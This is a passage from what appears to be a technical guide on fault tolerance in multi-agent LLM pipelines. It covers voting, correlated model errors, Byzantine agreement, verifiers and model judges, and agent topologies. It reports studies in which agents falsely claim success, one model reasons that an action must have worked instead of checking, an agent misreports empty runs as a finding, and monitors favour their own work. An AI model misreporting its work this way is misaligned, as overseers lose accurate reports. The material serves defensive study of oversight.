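The measured result is that one complete run. Meyerson and colleagues use their formulas to extrapolate to longer tasks and other error rates. For a task of $s$ steps, the required lead grows in proportion to $\ln s$ and the total cost in proportion to $s \ln s$, so a task ten times as long would cost only slightly more than ten times as much. These predictions assume that every step is equally difficult, which wasn't quite true even in this uniform puzzle, since one move took 18 rounds of voting.

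In the sample answers for that move, some agents made the same mistake. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but these agents read a list in the opposite direction and illegally moved disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was disk 2. Two of the three leading answers contained this move but described the resulting position differently, so MAKER counted them as separate candidates. If it had compared only the moves, it would have counted their votes together.

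### Which steps suit a vote

Voting works when the right answer is likely to come up and no single wrong answer is more likely. Giving each agent a small step makes both conditions easier to meet. Because errors compound, two agents that each do 100 steps will rarely produce identical work, so the orchestrator needs many more attempts before any answer builds up a lead. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per agent.

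The orchestrator also has to detect when two answers are the same. This is easy for a price or a disk move but difficult for a report, because five good reports will all be worded differently. Grouping answers by meaning can match "$5M" with "$5,000,000", but it might also match two sentences that differ only in the amount to be paid. Patel and colleagues advise against using their system for creative or subjective tasks. In their tests, contract analysis needed extra votes on 14% of actions, compared with 8% for financial documents.

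Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's summary of MAKER, describes the result as flawless execution of a known plan. The agents didn't have to discover the strategy or decide how to divide the task. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also let agents vote on how to divide up multiplication problems, and the system reached its 95% target when multiplying two six-digit numbers. But multiplication has one right answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about open-ended planning.

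In the payment pipeline, agents could usefully vote on the invoice total, the contract price and whether the two match. The final report doesn't need a vote, because a single agent can write it from the figures the others agreed on.

### How often agents make the same mistake

Copies of one model are often far from independent. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated samples from one model. At 0.53, even an unlimited number of samples is equivalent to fewer than two independent votes. MAKER's errors looked far less correlated, since two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves never failed on the same move. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Disk moves are almost equally easy, whereas ordinary questions vary in difficulty and samples tend to get the same hard ones wrong.

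Anthropic observed similar uniformity when agents made free choices. Eighteen of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was free to build anything impressive, more than half chose a compiler or a ray tracer, and they ran into similar failures.

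These choices weren't errors, but they show that randomness creates little variation between agents with the same model and context. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and often run on different models. But a panel of identical contract checkers closely resembles the laboratory setting, because every checker gets the same prompt and documents.

Changing the prompts is the easiest way to add variety. *Model Capability Dominates* considered giving each attempt a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, and concluded that the idea is intuitive but wrong.

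### Whether different models restore independence

Using different models helps somewhat, but much of the correlation between their errors remains. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, versus 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, versus 13% by chance.

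More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Among the 71 models, sharing a company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in a single model's accuracy raised it by more than 5 points. A panel made up of each company's best model may therefore be less independent than its operator expects.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted the most common label from 100 people as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have reached about 94%.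 On two related tests, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped.

Some of these items are ambiguous, and the models may share a reasonable interpretation that most people reject. This could inflate the correlation, but Kohli found a similar result on a different task, where models chose the better of two answers and the panel was about 93% accurate.

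On 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote scored below the best model partly because of these correlated errors and partly because weak models had the same vote as strong ones. Even with equal votes, 15 independent models with the same average accuracy of about 75% would have scored roughly 98%.

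The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so a panel can be useful when nobody knows which model is best for a task. But the operator should compare the panel with the strongest available model. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) notes that well-known studies of voting mostly report gains over a single model's own baseline, an easier test to pass.

If a panel contains several models from one family, giving each family one vote can help. With one vote per model, five near-copies could outvote two models that worked more independently. *Hidden Clones* (2026) shows that voting by family works best when the families differ in size, errors are more similar within families than between them, and each family is right more often than not.

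None of these measures helps if every model searches the same incomplete index. The pipeline would need an independent source, such as the supplier's own copy of the amendment.

### Agreement without a trusted vote counter

If the agents have to reach a decision among themselves, rather than send their votes to the orchestrator to count, a faulty agent can do more damage by telling different agents different things. Computer scientists call such arbitrary behaviour a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors.

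Three agents can't reliably tolerate one such fault. Suppose agent B has to tell A and C whether to pay an invoice. A hears "pay" from B, but C reports that B said "hold". A would receive these same messages whether B gave two different answers or C misreported B's answer, so A can't tell which agent is faulty. This assumes that B's messages have no digital signature to prove what B told C.

Adding a fourth agent, D, solves the problem. A, C and D tell each other what they heard from B, and each follows the majority of the three reports. If C is faulty, A and D still have two reports of "pay" against one of "hold". If B is faulty, the other three relay its messages accurately, so they all have the same three reports and reach the same decision even if B told them different things.

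The argument against three agents also works for three groups of $f$ agents, where all the agents in any one group may be faulty. So tolerating $f$ arbitrary faults takes at least $3f+1$ agents.

With a trusted vote counter, $2f+1$ agents are enough to tolerate $f$ faulty ones. Each agent sends one vote to the counter, so a faulty agent can't give different answers to different members. If the $f+1$ honest agents all give the right answer, they outvote the $f$ faulty ones. Five contract checkers can tolerate two faults, whereas without a trusted counter the group would need seven.

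Patel and colleagues also use $2f+1$, but they justify it by treating wrong answers as crashes. That isn't quite right, because an agent with a wrong answer still casts a vote, unlike a crashed agent, which sends nothing. The smaller number works in their system because a central program counts the votes. An orchestrated pipeline has the same advantage, but only if the orchestrator can be trusted.

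### Weighting votes by confidence

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol that gives more weight to confident agents. Each agent first answers the question and receives a confidence score. It then adopts the answer of any agent it receives messages from whose score is higher than its own. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

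The researchers tested two ways to measure confidence. In one, they asked the model to state a number between 0 and 1. In the other, they fed the model's internal activations into a small classifier trained to recognise when that model's answers are correct. The second method requires access to those activations, which companies that offer their models only through an online interface don't normally provide.

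Each group had seven agents, six of which the researchers called Byzantine. The table shows the results when all the agents could communicate with each other.

| Source of confidence | Task | Agents right at first | Agents right at the end | Correct group decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | Mathematics | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Stated by the model | Safety judgements | 26% | 30% | 30% |
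| Internal activations | Mathematics | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Internal activations | Safety judgements | 14% | 100% | 100% |

With internal activations, the group decision was correct every time in all the arrangements Zheng and colleagues tested. This doesn't contradict the rule that fewer than a third of the agents can be faulty, because the "Byzantine" agents were just weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside GPT-4o mini, and didn't lie or coordinate. In the mathematics test with stated confidence, 70% of first answers were correct, so the six weaker agents must have been right about 65% of the time.

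The evidence is also thin, because each task had only ten questions. Ten correct decisions out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. The researchers chose these questions because strong models tended to get them right and weak models wrong.

Stated confidence could make the vote less safe if an agent lies. An agent that claims a confidence of 1.00 would beat six honest agents that each report 0.95, because the rule compares average confidence before the number of supporters.

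Even a perfect agreement protocol guarantees only that the honest agents reach the same decision. If all the checkers rely on the outdated valve contract, they can agree on €12,400 even if the protocol works correctly. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9% of the items on which they all agreed.

Discussion before the vote can also hide the right answer. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that, pooled across the group, pointed to the right one. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

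## Checking a subagent's work before it is used

Voting can't expose a mistake that all the agents share, so a pipeline also needs checks that don't rely on agreement between agents. A verifier is a test, rule, model or person that accepts or rejects a result before the pipeline uses it.

### Six checks on one misread invoice

Suppose the subagent that reads the valve invoice makes one of two mistakes. It might swap two digits in the €12,400 total and return €14,200, with everything else correct. Or it might misread the €62 unit price as €82 and calculate the total from that, returning a record that is wrong but adds up: 200 valves at €82 for €16,400.

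| Check | What it can establish | Total misread as €14,200 | Price misread as €82, total recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | The record has every field, in the right form | Misses it | Misses it |
| Rule on values | The values fit each other and stay within set limits | Catches it, since 200 × 62 is 12,400 | Misses it, unless €82 breaks a price limit |
| Executable test | The software gives the right result on cases with known answers | Catches it only if the subagent also misreads the test invoices | The same |
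| Comparison with the source | The values match the original document | Catches it | Catches it |
| Second model's judgment | The record seems right, given what the model can read | Probably catches it | May catch it if the model also gets the PDF |
| Human review | The same, plus anything the person knows that no file contains | Probably catches it | Probably catches it if the person opens the PDF |

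Executable tests are much more useful for code than for invoices, because a program can run the code a subagent writes. The nearest equivalent for invoices is a set of old ones with known totals. Running the subagent on these after every model update would reveal whether it now misreads a certain layout, but would not catch a one-off error on a new invoice.

Comparing the subagent's output with the source is easy when the PDF contains searchable text. If the PDF is a scan, software has to read the image again and could misread a smudged 6 the same way both times. The source also has to be the right one. The PDF would confirm a price of €62 even though the amendment had lowered it.

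The first two checks use almost no resources, so it makes sense to run them on everything. They can catch mistakes by even very capable models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could generate) too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities. A rule that stops the analysis when more than a few answers are empty would have exposed the problem.

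### How many errors get through

Let $e$ be the share of results that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong results that the verifier catches, and $f$ the share of good results that it wrongly rejects. Among the results it accepts, the share that are still wrong is

$$\frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d)+(1-e)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 invoice records are wrong, and a verifier rejects 80% of wrong records ($d = 0.8$) and 5% of correct ones ($f = 0.05$). It accepts 20 of the 100 wrong records and 855 of the 900 correct ones, so about 2.3% of the 875 accepted records are wrong.

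The verifier also rejects 45 good records, 36% of its 125 rejections. If a person reviews the rejections, that share of the work is wasted. If the subagent redoes them, it will get about one in ten of the good ones wrong. This share grows as the subagent improves. With only 1% of records wrong, the same verifier would reject 8 bad records and about 50 good ones. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong six times out of seven may stop looking closely.

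Adding a second verifier with the same rates would cut the share of wrong records from 2.3% to 0.5%, provided its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it misses the same errors as the first, it accepts the same 20 wrong records. Its false alarms also remove another 43 good records, so the share of wrong ones rises slightly, to 2.4%.

An operator can estimate $d$ and $f$ by planting errors in some records and running the verifier on those records and on known good ones. But according to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), a model judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so rates from one agent don't generally apply to another. Replacing the model behind a subagent is therefore a reason to estimate $d$ and $f$ again.

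### The generator-verifier loop

Anthropic's April 2026 guide to coordination patterns describes a loop in which a generator produces a result and a verifier either accepts it or rejects it with feedback. The generator revises rejected work until the verifier accepts it or the loop reaches a set number of rounds. Anthropic recommends this pattern when a wrong result would be worse than having to make another attempt.

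The guide's main warning is that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good "will rubber-stamp the generator's output". In the guide's example, the verifier checks the facts in each reply to a customer email against the product documentation, checks the tone against the brand's guidelines, and confirms that the reply covers every issue the customer raised. It reports the exact problem, such as a feature that belongs to a different price tier. For an invoice, the criteria could be that every value appears in the PDF, that quantity times price equals the total, and that the price matches the latest signed contract.

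The loop may never converge. Suppose the verifier applies the 5% price cut and rejects the record because the valves should cost €58.90. The generator rereads the PDF and finds €62, because that is what the supplier wrote. More rounds can't resolve this, since the mistake is in the invoice. When the rounds run out, Anthropic suggests either handing the case to a person or returning the best attempt with caveats. Caveats are useful in a report, but they don't stop a payment, so for a payment order the pipeline should hold the invoice and pass on both prices.

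A limit on rounds also matters for a reason that the guide doesn't mention. If the generator makes the same mistake every time, each round gives the verifier another chance to miss it. A verifier that catches 80% of errors, independently in each round, will accept a persistent error within three rounds with probability

$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488,$$

or about 49%, compared with 20% for a single check. Over five rounds it is 67%. The harness could reduce this risk by sending a case to a person if the generator resubmits an answer that the verifier has already rejected.

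### What model judges catch in agent runs

A model judge is a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the work is acceptable. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested such judges on a simulated refund desk, where a scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, confirms that the customer is eligible, issues the refund and writes a reply. Mohammadi planted one fault in each of 300 runs and left another 100 clean. The judge was a small open model, Qwen2.5 14B. One version read only the request and the final reply, while the other read every step and was told to check each one.

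When the judge read only the reply, it flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the clean ones. When it checked each step, it flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the clean ones. There were only 100 clean runs, so the true false alarm rate for step-by-step checking could still be as high as 3.6%.

Two thirds of the planted faults leave no trace in the reply. For instance, a refund issued without the eligibility check ends with the same message as a proper one. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. Its correct flags were therefore lucky guesses, which would have looked like detection if Mohammadi had reported only the faulty runs. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 99% of the faults but also rejected every clean run.

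Even the step-checking judge did badly on invented content in the reply. In 50 runs, the reply ended with an assurance that nothing in the run supported, such as that a subscription had been cancelled. The judge caught one of these assurances, about a voucher, in all eight of its runs, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. It also caught all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the policy for an invented product code, where the failed lookup was in the log.

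The test contained no invented tool results, because the simulator produced every response. Ordinary code can detect some invented results by checking the harness's log. The harness runs the tools itself, so the log shows whether a search that a subagent cites took place.

Planted faults may be easier to catch than natural ones. When Mohammadi had a live model run the desk, the model stopped too early in 13 of 60 runs. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13 early stops, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted ones in the same series of tests.

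*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied systems with several agents, including one built to provoke hallucinations. An older model, GPT-4o, read each agent's input and output. It caught 21% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 6% of good runs. Having each agent repeat its task three more times and flagging answers that disagreed with the majority caught 83% but wrongly flagged 46% of good runs. A small program trained on logs of normal runs caught 65% and wrongly flagged 12%.

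The last column of the table applies the formula above to these rates, assuming that 10% of results are wrong before the check.

| Test | Verifier | Errors caught | Good runs rejected | Accepted results still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi | Model judge, every step | 86% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Mohammadi | Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Mohammadi | Model judge, reply only | 61% | 33% | 6.0% |
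| Solomon and colleagues | Repeat and compare | 83% | 46% | 3.5% |
| Solomon and colleagues | Program trained on normal runs | 65% | 12% | 4.3% |
| Solomon and colleagues | Model judge (GPT-4o) | 21% | 6% | 8.6% |

The two tests used different tasks and errors, so rows from one can't be fairly compared with rows from the other. In the second test, the GPT-4o judge is barely better than no check. Repeating the task is more accurate but would reject half of all results. In a companion test, the GPT-4o judge caught 93% of biased answers, with 11% false alarms, perhaps because bias is more often visible in the wording than a false fact is.

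### False reports of completion

False claims of success, such as an agent reporting "Paid" when no order reached the bank, are especially hard for a judge to catch. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that records the agent's actual actions in a database. In airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in 45–48% of failed runs. Across models, this share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that the action must have worked instead of checking.

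Advani then asked five judges, with several prompts each, to tell false successes from real ones. Advani measured how often a judge gave the false success a more suspicious score than the real one in a random pair, where guessing would give 50%. The best combination of judge and prompt reached 64%, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't raise it. A simple classifier that weighs words and phrases reached 82–85% on tasks it hadn't seen in training.

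The judges seem to have treated confident language as evidence. They rated runs with phrases like "successfully updated" as more complete, regardless of what had happened. The best score came from a version in which Advani had removed the agent's closing message.

Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs for human review, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. That comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's set were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's set, so flagging 10% of the judge's runs could find at most about 22% of its false successes. The classifier still has clearly better pairwise scores, which don't depend on the proportion of false successes.

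The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do better. But the classifier also has limits. Half of the runs it flagged were fine, and it did much worse when Advani moved it from airline to retail tasks or vice versa. For higher stakes, Advani recommends checking the state of the system directly. In the payment pipeline, the harness can ask the bank whether the transaction exists and for what amount, regardless of how the subagent words its report.

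### Warnings that never reached the gate

A judge can also detect a problem without stopping anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) used randomly generated conversations to test a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In the first batch, the automatic gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of the 23 defects that reviewers confirmed.

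The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of those notes, 114 described a problem with the basket's contents or with confirming the order. But the judge could only score intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use the scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the judge's notes were false alarms, so using the notes in the gate might also have blocked many good orders.

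To estimate how many errors a verifier leaves behind, they use a formula from epidemiology. In the notation above, if a verifier rejects a share $q$ of all results, the original share of wrong results is

$$e = \frac{q-f}{d-f}.$$

In the invoice example, the verifier rejects 12.5%, and the formula correctly gives $(0.125-0.05)/(0.8-0.05) = 0.1$. If a gate never rejects, $q$, $d$ and $f$ are all zero and the formula becomes $0/0$. A month without rejections could therefore mean that every order was right or that the gate doesn't work.

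Human reviewers miss things too. Two people independently read 80 of the conversations without seeing the judge's notes. One flagged 15 and the other flagged nine. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of those, one reviewer had missed a real defect.

### The case for model judges, and shared errors

No program can test whether a report is clear, whether a search was thorough or which of two contract clauses applies. In such cases, the alternatives to a model judge are paying someone to read everything or checking little beyond the format. A judge can also catch errors that nobody thought to write a rule for. Mohammadi's eight rules missed all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, while the step-checking judge caught every one. Judging may also be easier than generating, because it's often easier to confirm that a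 clause supports a price than to find the clause in a long contract.

The main objection to using a model as a judge is that it makes the same mistakes as the generator. Even different models' errors can be so similar that Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. Sampling the same judge again helps even less. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three samples of the step-checking judge, which tripled the cost without a measurable gain. In 32 of the 42 cases where the vote missed an invented promise, none of the three samples had flagged it. Tests can have the same weakness. If one model misunderstands a task and writes both the program and its tests, the incorrect program may pass.

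Models also tend to favour their own work. *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves* describes experiments in which models wrote fixes for software bugs and then rated whether the fixes were correct. The bias was strongest when a model rated something it had just produced.

Using a different model in a fresh conversation avoids some of this bias, but access to independent evidence probably matters more. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, allowing the model to fix anomalies helped little until it also had a correct value to compare with. Even with evidence, a judge can be wrong. Advani's judges could read the tool responses and still accepted the agent's closing message. It is therefore safest to check what code can check first, then use a model judge for the questions code can't answer. For example, a program can check that the amount matches the PDF, and the judge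 can then decide whether the amendment covers these valves.

### Where to put the checks

Checking every handoff finds errors closer to where they start than a single check at the end of a run, but it requires more checks. Suppose each of four steps goes wrong 5% of the time, any wrong step makes the final result wrong, and every verifier has $d = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$. The pipeline repeats rejected work, and each new attempt is independent of earlier ones.

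| Placement | Accepted results still wrong | Steps run on average | Verifier calls on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 4.6% | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| A check after each step | 4.3% | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The error rates are almost the same because both designs check most errors only once. Checking each step saves some repeated work, since a rejection means redoing one step instead of four, but it needs more than three times as many verifier calls. Whether that saves compute overall depends on how much each step uses. A format check after every step is clearly worthwhile, while a judge that uses as much compute as the subagent may not be.

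The calculation overstates the value of the final check because it assumes that an early error is as easy to spot at the end as at the start. Mohammadi's reply-only judge shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. The final report on a misread invoice would list a payment of €16,400 for 200 valves, which looks normal. A final check should at least have access to the full log and the original documents.

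A check can prevent a wrong payment only if it runs before the bank receives the order, so the strictest check belongs immediately before the payment tool call. It should compare the account and amount in the call itself with the invoice PDF and the contract, because an earlier check of the invoice record can't detect an amount that the payment subagent changes afterwards. Once the call passes, the harness should send exactly that call, without asking the model to write it again. A mistake in the final report can wait for a check at the end, since the accounts staff can still correct it.

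## How the arrangement of agents affects fault tolerance

A verifier can only compare a result with evidence that reaches it. The information each agent receives depends on the system's topology, meaning which agents send information to which others. The topology also determines how much the system loses when one agent or message fails.

### Five arrangements

```
Chain                 A → B → C → decision

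Hierarchy             manager ⇄ A
                      manager ⇄ B
                      manager ⇄ C
                      manager → decision

Flat group            A ⇄ B,  B ⇄ C,  A ⇄ C
                      joint decision

Independent workers   A → combiner
                      B → combiner
                      C → combiner
                      combiner → decision

Mixed form            for example, a hierarchy plus A ⇄ B
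```

In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a hierarchy, a manager (usually the orchestrator) hands out tasks and collects the results, and the workers don't talk to each other. In a flat group, all the agents exchange messages and decide together. Independent workers never communicate with each other, and a combiner merges their results at the end. Mixed forms combine links from more than one arrangement.

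Suppose agent A checks the price in the valve contract, which an amendment set at €58.90. Either A finds the right price but its message gets lost, or A misses the amendment and reports €62.

| Arrangement | A's message is lost | A's message is false |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | B has no price. A timer can stop the run, but if only the price is missing from the message, B may carry on without it | B and C build on €62 |
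| Hierarchy | The manager can ask A again or give the task to B | The manager uses €62 unless it has another answer or the contract to compare with |
| Flat group | The price can still arrive through another agent that A has told | Every agent reads €62, and any agent that has seen the amendment can object |
| Independent workers | The combiner uses what it has and may not notice the gap | €62 goes into the combined result unless the combiner compares answers |
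| Mixed form | A second route can deliver the price if it branches off before the point of loss | The second route delivers €62 too |

How well a system tolerates an agent's mistake depends heavily on whether other agents worked on the same question, not only on how the agents are arranged. In a flat group where agent A reads contracts, B reads invoices and C writes reports, no other agent has an answer to compare with A's. If a manager in a hierarchy gives A and B the same contract, A's mistake shows up as a disagreement with B.

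A central agent can also cause failures by not passing information to the right agent. Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns gives the example of a subagent that finds a security flaw while another is assessing the software's architecture. The finding only helps if the orchestrator recognises its relevance and passes it on. In a message bus, a router sends each event to the agents that handle that type. If the router drops or misroutes an event, the system fails silently, because no agent does the work but nothing crashes.

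Agents can instead read from and write to a shared store, with no central agent. If one agent stops, the others continue. But a false entry is available to all of them at once, and two agents can keep responding to each other's entries without making progress. Anthropic therefore recommends a time limit or another explicit rule for ending the run. It also notes that production systems often mix patterns, for instance by using an orchestrator for the overall workflow and a shared store for one part of it.

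### Faulty agents in six early systems

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures how much performance falls when one agent in each of six existing systems is made unreliable. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are far behind current models.

| Arrangement | Systems | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final result | Average drop in performance |
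|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | MAD; AgentVerse | Debater; solver | Judge; critic | 5.5% |
| Flat | Camel; SPP | Assistant; programmer | User agent; AI assistant | 10.5% |
| Linear | MetaGPT; Self-collaboration | Code engineer; coder | Test engineer; tester | 23.7% |

The researchers created faults in two ways. AutoTransform has a language model rewrite an agent's instructions so that the agent still does its job but adds errors that are hard to spot. AutoInject changes the agent's messages instead, by default replacing a fifth of the lines or sentences in each message with wrong ones. The researchers tested the agents on writing short programs, solving arithmetic puzzles, translating sentences and judging which of two answers was better.

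The three arrangements ranked in the same order with both models and both kinds of fault. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to a top agent that sees several attempts at the same subtask. In MAD, two debaters answer the same question, so if one is faulty, the judge still has the other's answer. In Self-collaboration, only one coder writes a program, so the tester has no alternative to choose.

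The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers tested Self-collaboration and SPP only on programming, where faults caused an average drop of 22.6%, compared with 4.7% in translation. They tested both hierarchical systems on all four tasks. Depending on how they averaged the scores, this could have made the linear and flat systems look worse. The paper's conclusion also gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical systems under the two kinds of fault, which don't fit the 5.5% reported elsewhere.

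Faults in agents that give instructions seemed to do more harm than faults in agents that carry them out. MetaGPT solved 22.0% of the programming problems with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty coder. Camel solved 25.3% with a faulty instructor and 29.3% with a faulty assistant. Each difference is only seven or eight problems out of 164, but both are consistent with Xie and colleagues' finding that errors spread much further from a hub than from a worker.

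Obvious errors were sometimes less damaging than subtle ones. When the researchers raised the share of bad lines in a message from 40% to 60%, three systems did better, because other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. In one run, an agent fixing a planted bug also fixed an older one nearby. In another example, agents accepted faulty code because a comment claimed that the bug had been corrected.

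Huang and colleagues then tried two protections. The Challenger adds to every agent's instructions so that each agent can question the work it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects errors. The table shows the share of programming problems that Self-collaboration solved.

| Fault | No protection | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
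| Rewritten instructions | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Altered messages | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

With rewritten instructions, the two protections together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost. The paper's headline claim of up to 96.4% recovery comes from this result, which covers one system, one task and one kind of fault. The programs were also short, and an agent could judge them from the problem statement alone, which it couldn't do with an outdated contract price.

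### Lost and damaged messages

Zhou and colleagues studied faults in the messages between agents. They ran more than 29,000 executions on 100 tasks, covering online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, in three arrangements:

```
Sequential     planner → worker → verifier → decision

Flat           planner → worker → verifier → decision
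               worker → decision  (direct link)

Hierarchical   supervisor → worker → supervisor
```

The "flat" system is the sequential chain with one extra link, rather than a group of peers. The link carries the worker's evidence directly to the agent that makes the decision. In the hierarchical system, a single supervisor delegates the task, verifies the evidence and makes the decision, so the evidence has only one route.

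A program between the agents dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages, or replaced them with old ones. Under these faults, the flat system succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential system in 3.3% and the hierarchical system in 3.2%.

The size of this gap depends heavily on where the faults occurred. Five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affected the worker's evidence on its way to the verifier or supervisor. The flat system's direct link branches off just before that point, and the researchers left it intact. When they damaged a message earlier in the run, the direct link made almost no difference.

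| Fault | Flat system's advantage over the sequential system |
|---|---|
| Request to the worker lost | At most 0.5 points |
| Tool result lost | At most 0.7 points |
| Tool result altered | At most 0.3 points |
| Worker's evidence lost | 66.5 points |
| Worker's evidence altered | 42.3 points |

Some tasks required the final result to be both correct and supported by the expected evidence. One run on the discussion forum gave the right answer but counted as a failure because three evidence fields had gone missing. A success rate of 3% therefore doesn't mean that 97% of answers were wrong.

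A system without a second route can still recover if the worker looks something up again. In the website administration tasks, the worker consults tables repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs in which a sequential or hierarchical system using DeepSeek lost a tool result. In 82 of them, the worker received a later table, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs without a later table all failed. When the same systems lost the finished evidence instead, the worker never made another tool call and every run failed.

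Changing the model helped much less than adding the link. On the same faulted runs, switching to another of the three models fixed between 0.2% and 4.5% of failures, while switching to the flat arrangement fixed between 19.3% and 27.0%. Even a better model can't recover the information in a message that never arrives unless it has another source. However, none of the three models was among the strongest available, and a stronger one might accept incomplete evidence less often.

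### Silent failures and ways to recover

Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent. The rate was 76.2% when a message arrived with part of its content missing, 26.3% when its content was altered, 2.3% when the request to the worker was lost, and zero when the evidence was lost or missed its deadline.

The extra link mainly prevented visible failures, such as those from lost evidence. Silent failures were almost as common in flat runs (16.6%) as in sequential runs (17.6%). Because the flat system failed much less often overall, silent failures made up 51.6% of its failures, compared with 18.6% in the sequential system. An operator who adds a second route will see fewer alarms, but the remaining failures will be harder to find.

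Zhou and colleagues also tested two kinds of protection. One resends lost messages and discards duplicates. The other checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if not. In a set of 106 failures, resending fixed 72 and checking the evidence fixed the other 34, with no overlap. The split reflects the mix of faults in that test, but a pipeline needs both protections because resending does little for a message that arrived with a wrong price, and checking the evidence doesn't help a worker that never received its task.

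To recover from a corrupted message, an agent has to fetch the evidence again from its source, for example by reloading a web page, because another copy of the message would contain the same error. Reloading only when a check fails avoided two web requests per fault-free run, a saving of 13% to 15% compared with reloading every time.

A smaller experiment shows where recovery stops working. The researchers applied the same corruption to more and more of the routes and counted how many of 18 runs succeeded, first without protection and then with both kinds of protection.

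| What the corruption affected | Sequential, before and after protection | Flat, before and after protection |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first handoff of evidence | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| The handoff and the newly fetched evidence | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every route for evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchies, but in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the hierarchy did as badly as the chain. The two studies use the same names for different arrangements of agents, and they test different faults.

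| | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Several agents attempt the same subtask, and a top agent sees their answers | One supervisor receives evidence from one worker |
| Flat | Agents send messages in both directions | A chain with an extra link from the worker to the decision |
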